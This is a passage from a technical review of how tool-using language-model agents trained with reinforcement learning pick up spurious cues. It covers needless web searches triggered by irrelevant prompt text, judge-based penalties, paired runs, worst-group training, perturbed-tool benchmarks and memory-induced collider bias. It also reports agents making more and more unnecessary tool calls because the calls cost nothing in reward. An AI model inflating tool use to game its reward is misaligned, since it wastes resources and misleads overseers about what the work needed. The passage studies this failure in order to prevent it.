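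"Competence" may not be the right word either, since the agent solved about 90% of GSM8K problems both before and after training without a cue. Training did not improve its performance, which could matter because of how GRPO works. Suppose four of the eight attempts at a factual question use search and three of them succeed, while only one of the other four does. Training then makes searching more likely after that text, including the cue. If using Python makes no difference to the score, training does not favour it in this way. On this reading, a cue becomes linked to a tool when the tool earns extra reward during training, however skilled the agent already is. A useful test would be to train the agent on problems that it can solve only with Python, with a code cue attached.

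All the results come from one model trained for 30 steps, with one run per condition. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain an increase of 39 points, but it could explain the differences between individual cues.

### Why rewarding the answer leaves the shortcut in place

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent searches on a mathematical question with the cue, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be its chances of a correct answer with and without searching. Its expected reward is

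$$c_0 + p\,(c_1 - c_0).$$

If searching neither helps nor hurts, the reward is the same for every $p$, so training does not push $p$ down. On GSM8K, the web-index cue raised the search rate by 39.2 points and lowered the score by 1.4 points. Even if the extra searches caused the whole loss, each one reduced the reward by only about 0.04 on average. The main experiments did not provide even this weak signal, because no mathematical question in training carried the cue.

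Agents can also learn to make more needless calls without a cue. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) point out that if calls carry no penalty, an agent gains by calling a tool even if it raises the chance of success by only one in ten thousand. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for final answers, the average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. When they later deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers, calls fell by two thirds and average accuracy by about one point. By contrast, *Diversity Over Frequency* reports that agents working with images often stopped using their tools under standard training, even while their answers improved.

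### Judging each call

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by supervising the choice of tool directly. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the tool and the tool's input, and judges whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each call it considers unnecessary costs 0.5:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of calls judged unnecessary}).$$

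With this reward, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of mathematical questions, with or without the cue. When the web-index cue was present, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8% on GSM8K and from 53.4% to 55.2% on DeepMath.

It is unclear why this worked, because no training question combined mathematics with the cue, so the penalty could never apply to the shortcut itself. The agent may have learned the judge's criterion and applied it to new combinations, or it may have searched less on all questions, including the factual ones that needed a search. The published results for this agent can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only mathematical questions, where never searching is a good policy.

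The penalty is large enough that the agent could plausibly learn to stop searching even when it needs to. Training without a cue raised accuracy on Natural Questions from about 25% to 55%, so searching was worth at most about 0.30 of reward per question. If the agent searches once per question and the judge rejects more than 60% of searches, the agent earns more reward by not searching. The judge also applies the standard of a "competent model", which may know facts that a small agent has to look up. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that prompts discouraging unnecessary tool calls also suppressed necessary ones.

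The judge adds knowledge of what is relevant that the agent's rewards do not contain, such as the fact that algebra rarely requires a web search. The judge doesn't need to be told which cue is misleading, so in principle it could also help against cues that nobody has noticed. But it is itself a language model reading the same question, and its biases become part of the reward.

Another approach is to measure whether a tool helps instead of asking a judge. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) intervene on the call itself by running the same model on each question twice, once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and comparing the scores. With one large open model and a web search, 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling without the tool improved, and 32% of those that had been good got worse. *ToolVision* (2026) uses a similar paired measurement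 in training and rewards successful tool use only on questions where tools help the model being trained. Paired runs need extra attempts and a way to score the answers. Neither paper tests an irrelevant cue, so we can only infer that paired measurement would prevent the shortcut.

### Random cues and worst groups

A designer who knows the cue can attach it at random instead. Yang and colleagues in effect tested this for the answer-format cue, by varying the share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual:

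| Share that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

At 50% the cue is unrelated to the kind of question. The shortcut had already disappeared at 70%, when the cue still usually appeared with factual questions, so a minority of counterexamples was enough, as in the mazes. The exact threshold is uncertain because the increase was slightly larger at 50% than at 70%, which suggests that single runs vary by a couple of points.

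Following Sagawa and colleagues, Yang and colleagues define groups by task and cue, but they did not train for the worst group, so the effect of such training here can only be inferred. In the main experiments, two of the four groups (mathematical questions with the cue and factual questions without it) are empty, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples.

In the driving example, the worst-group score exposed the shortcut because following brightness led to mistakes. Here, a needless search seldom changes the answer, so even with all four groups present, the group with the lowest accuracy would probably be the one with the hardest questions. To expose the shortcut, the score would also have to count needless calls, which again requires a judge or paired runs.

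Worst-group training can help on language tasks when a shortcut does cause errors. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In this task, words such as "never" were correlated with contradiction. With early stopping, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine worst-group training with GRPO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They raised accuracy on the worst group in a mathematics benchmark from 33.9% to 39.6%. Their main method groups questions by how often the model currently solves them. These groups probably wouldn't isolate the web-index shortcut, because the cue hardly changes how often the agent succeeds.

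### Randomised tools and misleading names

*AgentRobustBench* tests a broader form of randomisation. It applies 22 kinds of change to 199 tool-use tasks and measures how much accuracy 21 models lose. The table shows the loss, in percentage points, for a model with 3 billion parameters after standard reinforcement learning and after the same training on randomised examples:

| What changes | Example | Standard training | Randomised training |
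|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Typing errors | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Tool names and stated costs or speeds | A wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast" | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool responses | A timeout on the first call | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomised training closed about a quarter of the gap in the last two rows, did not help with duplicate tools, and left accuracy on the unaltered tasks about the same. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of one model lost 50.9 points in the third row, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 42.9.

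The training examples contained no failed tool responses, so the improvement in the last row came from other kinds of variation. *AgentRobustBench* attributes the gain to more persistent retrying. The share of failed cases in which the agent did not try another call fell from 47% to 34%.

The third row is closest to the experiments with cues. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested that it was fast or cheap, even when its description listed a higher cost. Randomising only the text and the available tools, which was unrelated to this error, raised accuracy on these cases from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included the relevant variation, in names, costs and speeds, raised it to 30.3%.

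Even the relevant kind may leave the agent a shortcut. In these examples the misleading suffix belongs to the wrong tool, so an agent could improve by avoiding suffixes instead of reading the descriptions. Giving the correct tool the suffix half the time would remove this shortcut.

### Cues that an agent stores for itself

Some agents save notes on past tasks and retrieve them for similar tasks later, which can produce shortcuts without further training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a simulated household robot. A heating task leads the agent to retrieve notes that mention a microwave, and it also makes the microwave the right place to go. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a retrieved note mentions one. Its next note records that action, which adds to the evidence for using the shortcut again.

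Memory can also create a correlation between two things that have no common cause. Suppose an attempt succeeds if the plan is good or the task is easy, and the agent stores only successes. Every stored attempt with a bad plan must then have had an easy task, so bad plans seem to go with easy tasks even if the two are unrelated across all attempts. This is collider bias, which comes from selecting cases by a shared effect.

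On the household tasks, adding one memory system to a 27-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. In tests built around correlations with an unrecorded cause, the memory system also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 7.3% to 61.8%.

The paper's remedy, CAMEL, changes how the memory stores and ranks notes:

1. Subtract from each note's vector the average of the notes written in the same situation, which removes their shared context.
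2. Decide whether to store a note by its novelty, not by whether the attempt succeeded.
3. When retrieving notes, prefer those whose relevance score changes little if the query moves in directions that mainly distinguish situations.

With another memory system and model, CAMEL cut the rate of spurious reasoning from 57.6% to 38.3% on the same kind of test and raised accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. Nobody has to name the misleading cue, because the program finds the directions in step 3 from the stored notes. But it treats whatever differs mainly between situations as irrelevant, so it can also push down notes whose value depends on the situation.
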